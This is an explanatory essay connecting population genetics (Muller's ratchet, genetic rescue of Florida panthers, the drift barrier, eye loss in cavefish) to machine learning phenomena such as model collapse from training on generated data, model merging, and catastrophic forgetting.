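In mutation-accumulation experiments on microbes, researchers repeatedly start a new colony from a single randomly chosen cell. A colony that doubles 25 times between transfers ends with over 33 million cells, but its effective size is only about 12.5. As *Warmer temperatures enhance beneficial mutation effects* explains, almost any mutation that isn't lethal can reach fixation under these conditions. Fitness usually falls in the long run, but short experiments sometimes produce lines fitter than their ancestor. We would expect this if drift has no direction of its own and the mutations determine whether fitness rises or falls.

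Lin Chao found evidence of the ratchet in 1990 with φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. He put 20 lineages through repeated bottlenecks, and their fitness declined. The virus's genes are on separate segments, which two viruses in the same cell can exchange. *Microbe Profile* describes later experiments in which low-fitness viruses that infected the same cell produced offspring fitter than either parent. According to *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution*, other laboratory experiments have shown the ratchet's effects in RNA molecules, bacteria and yeast.

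In the most dramatic laboratory result, reported in *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena*, all 20 lines of the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena thermophila* died out within 16 single-cell bottlenecks. This result is harder to interpret because the paper considers ordinary mutations an unlikely explanation for such rapid extinction, even though it resembles mutational meltdown. The species divides one of its two nuclei without sorting the chromosomes precisely, so cells gain and lose whole chromosomes. The extinctions therefore show how quickly a lineage can decay when selection can't remove defective cells, but they can't be used to estimate how quickly small mutations would destroy one.

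### The rescue of the Florida panther

By the mid-1990s, only 20 to 30 Florida panthers were left, more than 1,000 kilometres from the nearest other pumas. Onorato, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-generational benefits of genetic rescue*, estimate that the panthers' effective population size had fallen to 2.7. At that size, a population loses about 19% of its remaining genetic diversity per generation. About 85% of the panthers had kinked tails, and 55% of the males examined had undescended testicles.

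In 1995, wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas into the panther population. Introducing new genetic variants in this way to improve a population's fitness is called genetic rescue. Five of the females are known to have had young that survived to join the population's records. In the most recent group of panthers, 22% had kinked tails and 7% had undescended testicles. The effective population size had risen to about 62, and in 2023 there were between 120 and 230 adults and near-adults.

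Panthers with mixed ancestry had fewer of these defects than panthers with almost entirely Florida ancestry, which is strong evidence that the new genes helped. Kittens with more Texas ancestry also survived better, which matters more than having fewer kinked tails. Better conditions could in principle explain part of the recovery, since there was no untreated panther population for comparison.

The rescue hid harmful variants more than it removed them. Many are recessive, meaning they do little harm unless an animal inherits two copies. In *Genetic rescue of Florida panthers reduced homozygosity*, Aguilar-Gómez, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared panther genomes from before and after the rescue. The share of the genome where an animal's two copies differed had more than doubled. The total number of harmful variants per animal had not clearly changed, but fewer came in matching pairs.

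This protection may not last. In their simulations, a rescued population with an effective size of 50 quickly became fitter, but its fitness dropped again within 20 generations, or about 90 years for panthers. After about 100 generations, it was only slightly fitter on average than a population without the rescue. The benefits that Onorato and colleagues observed over five generations are consistent with this forecast. A lasting recovery probably requires a larger population or more immigrants.

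Adding more immigrants does not always help a small population, because animals from a large population can carry many hidden recessive variants that become dangerous if the population they join stays small and inbred. Mawass and colleagues cite simulations in which a steady supply of migrants from other small populations gives much of the benefit with less risk, because selection has already removed many of the worst recessive variants from those populations.

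### The drift barrier

Drift also limits how far selection can refine a trait in a population that isn't declining. As a trait improves, further improvements tend to be smaller. Once the next improvement raises fitness by much less than 1/Nₑ, it is little more likely to spread than a neutral change, and slightly harmful changes are almost as likely to spread. Michael Lynch used this "drift barrier" to explain why organisms don't copy their DNA more accurately.

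His argument concerns variants that raise the mutation rate. In a sexual species, such a variant is soon separated from most of the mutations it caused, because they are on other chromosomes. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains that its disadvantage therefore about equals the harm from one generation of extra mutations. If the variant causes one extra harmful mutation per 100 births, and each one lowers fitness by 1%, then s is −0.0001. By the haploid formula, the variant reaches fixation about 90% as often as a neutral one in a population of 1,000, but almost never in a population of 100,000.

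Species with larger effective populations should therefore copy their DNA more accurately, and broadly they do. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that mutation rates per DNA letter per generation are two to three orders of magnitude lower in single-celled eukaryotes, which have huge populations, than in vertebrates. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, found a similar pattern in 14 species for mutations that insert or delete DNA.

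A rival explanation is that more accurate copying is physically impossible or uses too much energy. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* provides some evidence against a hard physical limit. After researchers disabled one DNA repair system in asexual populations, some populations evolved lower mutation rates by other means. Cells seem to have unused ways to improve accuracy, although the experiment doesn't rule out that using them has drawbacks.

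The drift barrier explains differences between similar animals less convincingly. Effective population sizes vary much less among mammals than between mammals and microbes, so the expected differences in mutation rate are smaller. Atlantic herring have a large effective population and a low mutation rate, about 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ per DNA letter per generation. Cichlid fish from Lake Malawi have smaller effective populations and a higher rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. But *Moderate nucleotide diversity in the Atlantic herring* notes that the cichlids also live in warmer water. Cold may slow a fish's metabolism and lower its mutation rate, so this comparison can't separate the effect of population size from that of temperature.

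## Loss of rare knowledge in models trained on other models

Genetic drift requires only a finite population and repeated sampling, so it can happen to text as well as to genes. Language models learn largely from the web, and some of the text there now comes from earlier models. If each model learns from a finite sample of what the last one wrote, rare facts and expressions can disappear by chance. This is model collapse. (Data drift is something else: the world changes while a model stays the same.)

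### The experiment that made collapse famous

The first widely known demonstration came from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset, had it write another, and so on for nine generations.

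A model's perplexity is higher the worse it predicts real text. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, but training on generated text alone raised it again by 20 to 28 points. With a random 10% of the original data mixed into every generation, performance fell only slightly.

Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled remarks about churches, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Overall, later models produced more of the text to which the original model assigned the highest probability, but also some text that it would never have produced.

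Shumailov's team distinguishes early collapse, in which rare content disappears, from late collapse, in which the output varies little and hardly resembles the original data. They name three causes: finite samples, networks that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training methods. They consider the first the main cause, and it is the one that corresponds to genetic drift.

### Why resampling text is drift

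A very simple language model is a table of how often each word occurs. It generates M words by drawing them at random from the table, and the next model's table is a count of those words. Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that this process is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, with words in place of individuals. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out the connection in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*.

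A word with frequency p is missing from the next table with probability

(1 − p)^M.

If a word occurs once per million words, a sample of a million words has a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, no later word-frequency table will contain it. Nothing selects against the word, and its expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next. As with neutral gene variants, only one word remains in the end, and each word's chance of being the one left equals its original frequency.

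Real language models also use context. Riis illustrates how drift affects context with a model that predicts each word from the previous two. He fitted it to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and resampled 120,000 tokens per generation for ten generations. Rare word combinations disappeared, so the model had to rely on shorter contexts, and its prose became more generic. He doesn't claim that modern language models obey the same equations.

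### How soon something disappears

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, worked out when the first loss should occur. If each generation learns from N samples, an item with initial frequency p is gone by generation t with probability of about

e^(−2Np/t).

Here Np is the number of copies expected in the first sample. An item with ten copies has an even chance of being gone after about 29 generations. But a model knows many things, and the chance that it has lost none of them by generation t is the product of all their separate chances of survival:

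(1 − e^(−2Np₁/t)) × (1 − e^(−2Np₂/t)) × …

If a thousand items have ten copies each, at least one item will probably disappear within three generations. The average time to the first loss is proportional to N, so ten times as much data makes it ten times as long.

The team tested the law on a small neural network that learned to predict a sequence with 30 possible states and was then retrained repeatedly on 100,000 samples of its own predictions. They repeated the experiment 100 times, which took 31,054 training runs. A state first disappeared after 311 rounds on average, and the spread of these times closely matched the formula. They have not tested the law on large language models.

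Total collapse, where only one item remains, takes far longer than the loss of rare items. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that, in the same kind of model, the time it takes is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. There are around a quadrillion tokens of public text, so total collapse would take trillions of generations of models. The realistic danger is therefore the early loss of rare items.

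Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, an unlimited rise in error, the loss of rare data and the appearance of invented data. The same experiment can show collapse under one definition and not another.

### Real data as immigration

Small animal populations can recover lost variants from immigrants, and fresh human-made data can do the same for models. The biologist Giorgio Gilestro of Imperial College London has developed this comparison furthest. In the simplest model that Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, describes, each generation has three steps:

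1. Draw n samples from the parent model's output.
2. Add m samples of verified real data.
3. Set the child's probabilities to the frequencies in the combined sample.

He measures diversity as the chance that two randomly drawn items differ. Without real data, this falls towards zero. With real data, it settles at

H = H* × m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²),

where H* is the diversity of the real data. When real samples are a small minority, the fraction of diversity retained is approximately

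2m/(2m + 1).

A lineage of models retains two thirds of the real data's diversity if each generation trains on a single real sample among the others, and 95% if it trains on ten. This holds whether there are two hundred other samples or two million.

The total, n, drops out because a larger n slows drift but dilutes the real data just as much. Suppose we trace two items in the current model back through the generations. In each generation, the chance that they are copies of the same item is about 1/n, and the chance that one of them is a fresh real sample is about 2m/n. A real sample therefore turns up before a shared ancestor with probability 2m/(2m + 1). Wright found the same relation for migration between animal populations, and it underlies the conservation rule of thumb "one migrant per generation".

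A model can keep 95% of the diversity in the real data and still lose most of the distinct items. Suppose the data contains 1,000 equally common items and the model retains only 20 of them, also equally common. Two random items from the model would still differ 95% of the time, so this measure of diversity would barely fall despite the loss of 98% of the items.

Real data can protect a particular rare item only if it contains that item. An item with frequency p appears in a batch of m real samples with a probability of about 1 − e^(−mp), which is only 63% when m = 1/p. Something that occurs once in 10,000 real samples therefore needs at least 10,000 of them per generation. Even then, a single copy can easily be lost when the next generation is sampled. Choosing the data carefully helps. When Gilestro divided 1,000 simulated items into ten topics and used all the real data for one of them,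 about half of that topic's rare items survived. When he spread the same amount over all ten topics, 7% survived.

He also tested a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and generate new ones. The test started with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten numerals in three stroke thicknesses). Each new network learned only from digits that the previous one had drawn. Within fifteen generations, the thirty kinds had merged into one blurred shape. When 10% of each generation's training data was real, all thirty remained.

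This is good evidence that real data prevents collapse. The evidence that the number of real samples matters, rather than their share, is weaker because it comes mainly from the formula and the simulations. Gilestro cites research on data poisoning as support. It found that about 250 documents can teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models train on twenty times as much text as the smallest. But that result is about what a single model learns, so it doesn't show what a series of models would retain.

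Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Collapse or Thrive?* that adding a little synthetic data reduced error when real data was scarce, but adding any synthetic data increased error when real data was plentiful.

### Merging models as recombination

A lineage can also regain an ability from another lineage that still has it. Developers often merge models by averaging their weights, which Gilestro compares to sexual reproduction.

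In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that if offspring are an average of their parents, each cross halves a rare useful trait until it all but disappears. Genes avoid this because parents pass them on whole, but a model trained on the averaged output of several parents has Jenkin's problem. Suppose only one of four parent models produces a rare fact, once in 10,000 samples. The average of the four produces it once in 40,000. Training on one parent chosen at random would give a one-in-four chance of the original rate, so the expected frequency is the same. For very rare facts, the chance of survival is also the same, so using all four parents does not help preserve them.

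Averaging weights differs from averaging outputs, so the argument carries over only loosely. Gilestro trained three specialists from one language model, on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and then merged them. With a base model of half a billion parameters, the merged model scored 0.65 overall and the best specialist scored 0.59. With seven billion parameters, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81. Only the merged models were competent at all three kinds of task. This result resembles the Fisher–Muller effect in sexual populations.

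On harder tasks, the merged seven-billion-parameter model only equalled the best specialist, at 0.41. Averaging had diluted each specialist's skill, and the base model was too weak at these tasks to make up for it. Routing, which sends each question to the specialist trained for it, scored 0.50. It avoids dilution, but it's a poor match for recombination because the skills stay in separate models instead of combining in one descendant.

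Repeated merging can be much worse. In another experiment, three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. Every lineage learned the same six skills in a different order, and practised some examples of its earlier skills to avoid forgetting them. The table gives final accuracy across all six skills.

| Merging policy | Final accuracy |
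|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.79 |
| Always merge with an ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 0.27 |

Lineages that had to merge with each other kept pace with the unmerged ones for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Optional merging gave an early lead, 0.68 against 0.60, but no final advantage. The Fisher–Muller effect predicts roughly this result for optional merging when every lineage will eventually acquire every skill anyway, because recombination then speeds up learning without raising the final level.

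The cause of the fall is only partly clear. Two of the skills required conflicting answer formats, "yes/no" and "1/2", and a merged model can't follow both. But when Gilestro moved these two skills to the last two generations, accuracy began to fall in generation 4, before either was introduced. The timing seems to depend on how long the lineages have been training or how many skills they have learned, and the experiment can't separate the two.

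So far, models have become incompatible by learning different answers to the same question, not just by training apart for a long time. Gilestro tested whether pairs of image classifiers behave like biological populations, which can no longer interbreed after evolving apart for long enough, because mutations that are harmless in each population can be damaging in combination. He trained two networks on different classes of image for up to 6.4 times as long as their shared initial training. Each scored about 0.50 alone, and their merged version scored 0.955. Merging failed only when he deliberately taught the two networks contradictory labels, which reduced accuracy from 0.97 to as low as 0.03.

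### Keeping the old data

Most of the collapse experiments replace all the old data in every generation. Real training sets usually grow, because old web data remains available after a model is trained on it.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive small language models on simple children's stories. Error rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to it.

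Riis's version of the Wright–Fisher model helps to explain the difference. Replacing a fraction α of the text multiplies the variance that drift adds by α². If each generation adds an equal batch and deletes nothing, the second batch is half of the total, the third is a third, and so on. The variances then add up to at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the variance from one complete replacement, however many generations follow. With full replacement, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of the same kind for the error of linear models. In biological terms, it is as if the founders of a population never died and kept having offspring.

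Kazdan and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. They also tried keeping all the data but training each model on a random sample of fixed size. Error rose further than with the full dataset, but it usually levelled off. This setup may be closer to what happens when the web grows faster than computing budgets.

Increasing the sample size quickly enough can prevent collapse even when no real data is kept. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that, in a simple case, doubling the sample every generation limits the squared error to twice that of the first model. Genetic drift is likewise weak in a fast-growing population. If the training method is biased, the samples have to grow even faster.

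*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a stable model may still be worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Accumulating data prevents runaway error, but rare details can still disappear. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained face-generating networks on accumulated data, later networks still drew both men and women but no longer seemed to draw glasses.

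### Where trained models depart from the drift model

The Wright–Fisher model assumes that a child copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, but neural networks don't. In Gilestro's experiments, networks that generated sequences smoothed the data, giving some probability to items they had never seen. They collapsed more slowly than drift predicts, but kept producing spurious items. The digit-drawing network sharpened the data instead, favouring the most common kinds, and collapsed faster. Gilestro reproduced both biases by adding one adjustable setting to the copying step, so the drift model remains a useful baseline. But researchers have to measure the biases for each kind of network, and the formula alone can't determine how much real data a particular network needs.

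Sometimes selection matters more than drift. Yoon and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images, on its own pictures. The guidance scale, which controls how closely pictures follow the prompt, influenced collapse the most. High guidance exaggerated fine detail and low guidance blurred it. The effect of high guidance was like letting only the 5% of pictures with the most fine detail reproduce. Real data was a weak remedy. Even with 90% real images in every round, a standard measure of the difference from the original pictures doubled in six rounds. Adding real data is like immigration, which can replace variants lost by chance but may not keep up with steady selection in the wrong direction.

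Selection can also protect rare knowledge. People choose what to publish, and developers filter their training data. Riis shows that text gradually loses its complex structure when model output is republished without selection, but can keep more of it if publication rewards correctness, quality or novelty. Filtering can still discard useful material, such as failed attempts at a proof, from which a later model could learn how to search for one.

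Filtering out AI-generated text is difficult. *SynthSentry* (2026) reports that earlier research on model collapse provides no procedure for checking whether an unlabelled collection contains such text. *Position* (2026), a paper about communities with little available data, warns that automatic filters may mistake unusual human language for machine output. These errors would remove the rare material that the filters were meant to protect.

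Gilestro compares the permanent loss of knowledge to Muller's ratchet, but the two share only their irreversibility. The ratchet depends on new harmful mutations, whereas the simple collapse model includes only the loss of existing items. Real models also introduce new errors, such as the strange sentences in the OPT experiment, and random weight changes in Hintze's self-copying models caused a true mutational meltdown. These errors need a separate model because the drift equations don't include them.

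Whether the loss can be reversed also depends on what developers keep. A gene variant lost from a population returns only if another population reintroduces it or the mutation happens again. A company that has stored its old datasets and models can go back to them, as Lenski's team can thaw ancestral bacteria. The ratchet applies only if nobody has kept a copy or noticed what is missing.

### Whether deployed models have collapsed

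There is no public evidence that model collapse has occurred in a deployed frontier model. The founder of an AI consultancy told Techopedia the same in 2026, though one consultant's opinion is weak evidence by itself. Better evidence is that the best models have kept improving while AI-generated text has spread across the web. Developers also use synthetic data on purpose. In documented cases that Gilestro cites, it made up over 98% of the data used for alignment, the stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

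This evidence counts strongly against a general decline but only weakly against the loss of rare knowledge. A model could improve at mathematics and programming while forgetting a minor language or an obscure local custom, and the forgetting would barely affect its average benchmark scores. Schaeffer and colleagues expect this kind of partial loss, although they can't say how much will disappear or how quickly. They think a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely because real data accumulates and its quality is improving. According to Politis' *The Growing Problem with AI Mistakes*, Shumailov is less pessimistic than when he published his results, but still considers the problem "unlikely to solve itself".

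In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the existing experiments as fragmented, with inconsistent tests and measures. They are building shared software to make the experiments comparable. To detect a loss of rare knowledge in deployed models, researchers would need to ask successive models about the same rare facts. To attribute the loss to model collapse, they would also need to know how much of each model's training data came from earlier models, which companies rarely disclose.

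## Loss of abilities that are no longer used

Small populations can lose abilities by chance even while they need them. Populations of any size can also lose an ability once it stops affecting survival or reproduction. Many fish that live in dark caves are blind, and some bacteria that live inside insects have lost most of their genes. An unused ability can disappear in three ways:

- Selection no longer removes the mutations that damage it. This is called relaxed selection.
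- The ability uses energy or materials, so individuals without it leave more offspring.
- A mutation that improves something else damages the ability as a side effect. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy, or simply a trade-off.

### Telling the causes apart

Relaxed selection works slowly. Suppose a mutation breaks a certain gene in a fraction u of births. A haploid population of N individuals then produces Nu broken copies per generation. If nobody needs the gene, each broken copy has a 1/N chance of taking over, so losses reach fixation at a rate of u per generation, however large the population is. The chance that the population has lost the gene after t generations is about

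1 − e^(−ut).

If u is one in 100,000, this is about 10% after 10,000 generations and 63% after 100,000.

Loss can be much faster when it saves energy. If losing the gene raises fitness by s, each broken copy has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N, the loss happens about 2Ns times as fast as it would with no advantage. For a 1% advantage, that is 200 times as fast in a population of 10,000, but only about four times as fast in a population of 200. Loss through a trade-off happens as fast as the improvement that causes it.

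These differences suggest several tests.

| Evidence | Relaxed selection | Saved energy or materials | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of losses | Spread evenly over a long time | Early, if the saving is large | While the other ability improves fastest |
| Losses in separate populations | Mostly different | Mostly the same | The same, if the populations improve in the same way |
| Effect of a much higher mutation rate | Much faster loss | Faster loss only if suitable mutations are scarce | Little, unless improvement also speeds up |
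| Effect of the damaging mutation on fitness | None | Positive, because of the saving | Positive, because something else works better |

### The dispute over Lenski's bacteria

Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli* are well suited to these tests because they usually feed on glucose and several have evolved much higher mutation rates. Vaughn Cooper and Lenski published the first analysis in 2000, and Cooper's thesis, *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (2000), describes it in detail.

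Cooper and Lenski put bacteria into plates with a different food in each well and a dye that changes colour when cells respire. Of the 64 foods that gave usable results, the populations as a group had become worse at using nine by generation 2,000, 16 by generation 10,000 and still 16 at generation 20,000. Most losses had therefore happened early, while fitness was rising fastest, and many populations shared them. The three populations that had high mutation rates for most of the experiment had not lost significantly more than the others. Cooper and Lenski concluded that trade-offs were the main cause of the losses.

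The clearest case was ribose, a sugar that all twelve populations lost the ability to use within 2,000 generations. Cooper isolated seven new mutants of the ancestor that couldn't use ribose, and they were on average 1.4% fitter than the ancestor in the glucose broth. The mutation was also unusually common, because a mobile piece of DNA beside the ribose genes caused deletions so often that about one cell in 18,500 lost the ability per generation. This mutation rate and the 1.4% advantage would bring such cells to roughly 40% of a population by generation 500. But by then they had taken over seven of the twelve populations, so they probably also benefited from beneficial mutations elsewhere in their genomes. Separate populations can therefore lose the same ability partly because the mutation that removes it is common.

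Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation*, repeated the dye test and found similar declines. But the test also showed a decline on glucose, which the bacteria had certainly become better at using, and it failed to detect one population's new ability to use citrate. They therefore measured how fast the bacteria grew on each food. The table shows the number of combinations of strain and food in which growth was faster or slower than the ancestor's.

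| Mutation rate | Generation 20,000: faster | Slower | Generation 50,000: faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |
| Ordinary | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |

Strains with ordinary mutation rates had more gains than losses even after 50,000 generations without these foods. Some of the mutations that helped on glucose presumably helped on other foods too, and the bacteria may have fed on substances that other cells released. The losses were concentrated in strains with high mutation rates, as expected under relaxed selection. By generation 50,000, five of these seven strains grew more slowly than before on nearly every alternative food.

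A test at a lower temperature supported this explanation. Random mutations often make proteins less stable, and cooling can help unstable proteins hold their shape. At generation 50,000, there were 61 cases in which a strain with a high mutation rate could no longer grow on a food at the usual 37 °C. In 35 of these cases, the strain grew at 30 °C, compared with only 6 of 23 cases in the other strains.

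Under relaxed selection, the ability to use a food should decline most when it requires many genes not needed for glucose, because more mutations can damage it. Leiby and Marx found no such pattern. They also acknowledge that the only sure way to identify the cause of a loss is to test its mutations one at a time. Still, their growth measurements are better evidence than the dye results, and the many gains they found are more convincing because they had mostly chosen foods for which the dye had shown declines.

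In *The Origins of Specialization*, Vaughn Cooper (2014) accepted that accumulated mutations were steadily turning the bacteria into glucose specialists, but he still attributed the early losses to trade-offs. At the original rate of about one mutation per genome every 1,000 generations, few mutations could have accumulated under relaxed selection in the first 2,000 generations. The two explanations therefore mostly apply to different periods.

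Comparing populations by mutation rate can also mislead. Cooper's thesis shows that three populations already grew unusually slowly at 40 to 42 °C at generation 2,000, before their mutation rates rose. Their slow growth at generation 20,000, when their mutation rates were high, had looked like accumulated damage.

### How cavefish lost their eyes

The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, has sighted populations in rivers and blind ones in caves, and the two can interbreed. Knowable Magazine's *How the cavefish lost its eyes* reports that different cave populations lost their eyes through mutations in different genes.

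Eyes use a lot of energy. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* that vision accounts for 15% of resting metabolism in a 1-gram sighted fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram one. Eyeless cavefish probably save energy by not maintaining eyes, because their embryos still start to build them before the cells die. How much this saving raises fitness depends on how scarce food is, which few researchers have measured in the caves.

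Relaxed selection has had enough time to contribute to the loss of unused abilities in cave populations. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) cites an estimate that cave and river populations separated between 161,000 and 191,000 generations ago. If mutations break an unneeded gene once in 100,000 births, the chance that a cave population has lost it by now is 80% to 85%.

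However, sighted fish from the rivers sometimes enter the caves and bring working genes with them. In a model that Culver and colleagues describe, relaxed selection can be the main cause of blindness only if the immigration rate is below the mutation rate, here fewer than one immigrant per 100,000 fish per generation. Selection for blindness prevails if the advantage of being blind is more than 48 times the immigration rate, so a 1% advantage would be enough if there were fewer than one immigrant per 4,800 fish per generation. Frequent migration is therefore a strong argument that selection was involved.

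Trade-offs may also have contributed to eye loss in cavefish. Raising the activity of the gene *sonic hedgehog* in embryos makes the eyes degenerate and increases the number of taste buds. Cavefish also swim towards vibrations, which helps them find food in the dark. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* argues that selection for this behaviour contributed to eye loss, because genes for both map to the same two regions of the genome. Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish*, replies that this doesn't establish a trade-off, because each region contains many genes and different ones could affect the behaviour and the eyes.

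The evidence that one gene has two effects is better for skin colour. When researchers disabled the gene *oca2* in river fish, the fish became albino and slept less. Nobody has yet shown that sleeping less helps fish in caves.

Another test uses hybrids between cave and river fish. Nearly all the genetic variants from cave fish that affect eye size make eyes smaller, whereas some of those that affect the number of pigment cells increase it and others reduce it. Some biologists concluded that selection had removed the eyes and drift had removed the pigment. Culver and colleagues object that the difference may only reflect the kinds of mutation that arise. Random damage to an organ as complicated as an eye would probably shrink it in most cases, even without selection.

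Relaxed selection also leaves traces in DNA. Biologists compare the rate of mutations that change a protein with the rate of those that don't. The ratio is close to 1 if selection has no effect on the protein and well below 1 if selection removes most changes. *A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish* reports an average ratio of 0.55 for genes that mainly affect pigment in the cavefish *Triplophysa rosa*, and 0.25 in a surface relative. For pigment genes that also have other functions, the ratios were 0.25 in the cavefish and 0.19 in the surface relative, because selection continued to protect genes that the fish needed for something else.

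Culver and colleagues think both selection and neutral mutation contributed substantially to the loss of eyes and pigment. For the Mexican tetra, the energy measurements and the migration model make selection more likely than neutral mutation to be the main cause of eye loss.

### Bacteria with very small genomes

Relaxed selection and drift have had much greater effects in bacteria that live inside insect cells. The host supplies many of the substances that free-living bacteria must make, so these bacteria no longer need the genes for making them. The bacteria also pass from a mother insect to her offspring in small numbers, which weakens selection on the genes that remain useful.

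*Highly Reduced Complementary Genomes of Dual Bacterial Symbionts in the Mulberry Psyllid* (Yasuda, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) gives genome sizes of 158,000 to 174,000 base pairs for *Carsonella*, a bacterium that lives in sap-sucking insects called psyllids. *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* reports that the genomes of some similar symbionts barely exceed 100,000 base pairs. The smallest genome designed for a bacterium living on its own has 531,000 base pairs, and even that bacterium needs a rich growth medium.

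The shrinking eventually slows almost to a halt. The remaining genes mostly maintain the cell or make nutrients that the insect can't get from sap, so an insect may die if its bacteria lose one of these genes. In *Buchnera* and *Tremblaya*, two other groups of insect bacteria, much the same set of genes has survived for more than 200 million years. But *Hodgkinia*, which lives in cicadas, has degenerated rapidly in some hosts.

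### Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks

Neural networks can also lose abilities that they no longer practise. Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier knowledge or skills when a network trains on something new. It happens because the new training changes weights that the old task also uses. Disuse itself doesn't cause the loss, so a language model that nobody asks to translate Latin keeps that ability as long as its weights stay the same.

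Even a network with two weights can lose an old ability when it is trained only on a new task. Suppose the network takes inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the old task, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2, which the network produces with both weights at 1. In the new task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 3. Gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0. The network now outputs 4 in the old task instead of 2. Training on both tasks together would find weights of 3 and −1, which solve both, and this is one reason for replaying old data.

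Of the three biological causes, a trade-off is the closest match. Relaxed selection is a poor one, and shared parts show why. A pigment gene that has other functions is relatively safe from relaxed selection, whereas a weight that several tasks share is exactly where new training can do damage. A weight used only by the old task receives no gradient and stays as it was. (Evolution strategies are an exception, because their random noise changes every weight. The decline in general knowledge that Hoy and colleagues measured with this method does resemble relaxed selection.)

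Some forgotten knowledge comes back. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall every fact. They then trained it only on facts about new people. When the new answers overlapped with those in both sets, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the new answers overlapped only with those in B, recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. Recall of A then partly recovered, although the model never saw A again, and later declined slowly.

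Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a much simpler model, in which a list of numbers called a key represents the subject of each fact:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e.

Here μ is the part that all keys share, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys share. When training corrects the answer to a new fact, the model's internal representation of every old fact moves in the same direction, about α times as far.

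These movements add up when all the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary. Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 6 and the best wrong answer from the new part scores 1. If the common shift adds 8 to every answer from the new part, the wrong answer scores 9 and outranks the right one. The right answer still scores higher than the other old answers, so the model still has the fact but can't access it.

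Recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each representation to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, the part specific to each fact therefore shrinks. If the shift is three times as long as the specific part, rescaling cuts the specific part to 32% of its original length. Once the model has learned the new facts, this shrinkage makes them harder to recall too, so further training reverses the shift and the old facts reappear. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts keep building up and cause the slow, lasting loss.

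Interventions support this account. When the researchers subtracted the common shift in their small language model, the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update led to better recall of old facts than ordinary training did, with the same accuracy on new ones. Without this intervention, the pretrained model recovered old facts only if the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers. Real training data often contains such clues, so developers can't rely on a model to recover what it has forgotten.

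A little retraining often restores hidden knowledge too. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that this often takes only 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes through them. Knowledge that is really gone requires extensive retraining on the full dataset. A short round of retraining can therefore show whether knowledge is hidden or gone, which a low test score after fine-tuning can't.

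### Whether a lost ability can return

Organisms can also have hidden abilities. The bacteria that regained growth at 30 °C still had usable genes. In an experiment that Knowable Magazine describes, researchers transplanted a lens from a river-fish embryo into a cavefish embryo, and the cavefish's eye grew a retina and other parts it would normally lack.

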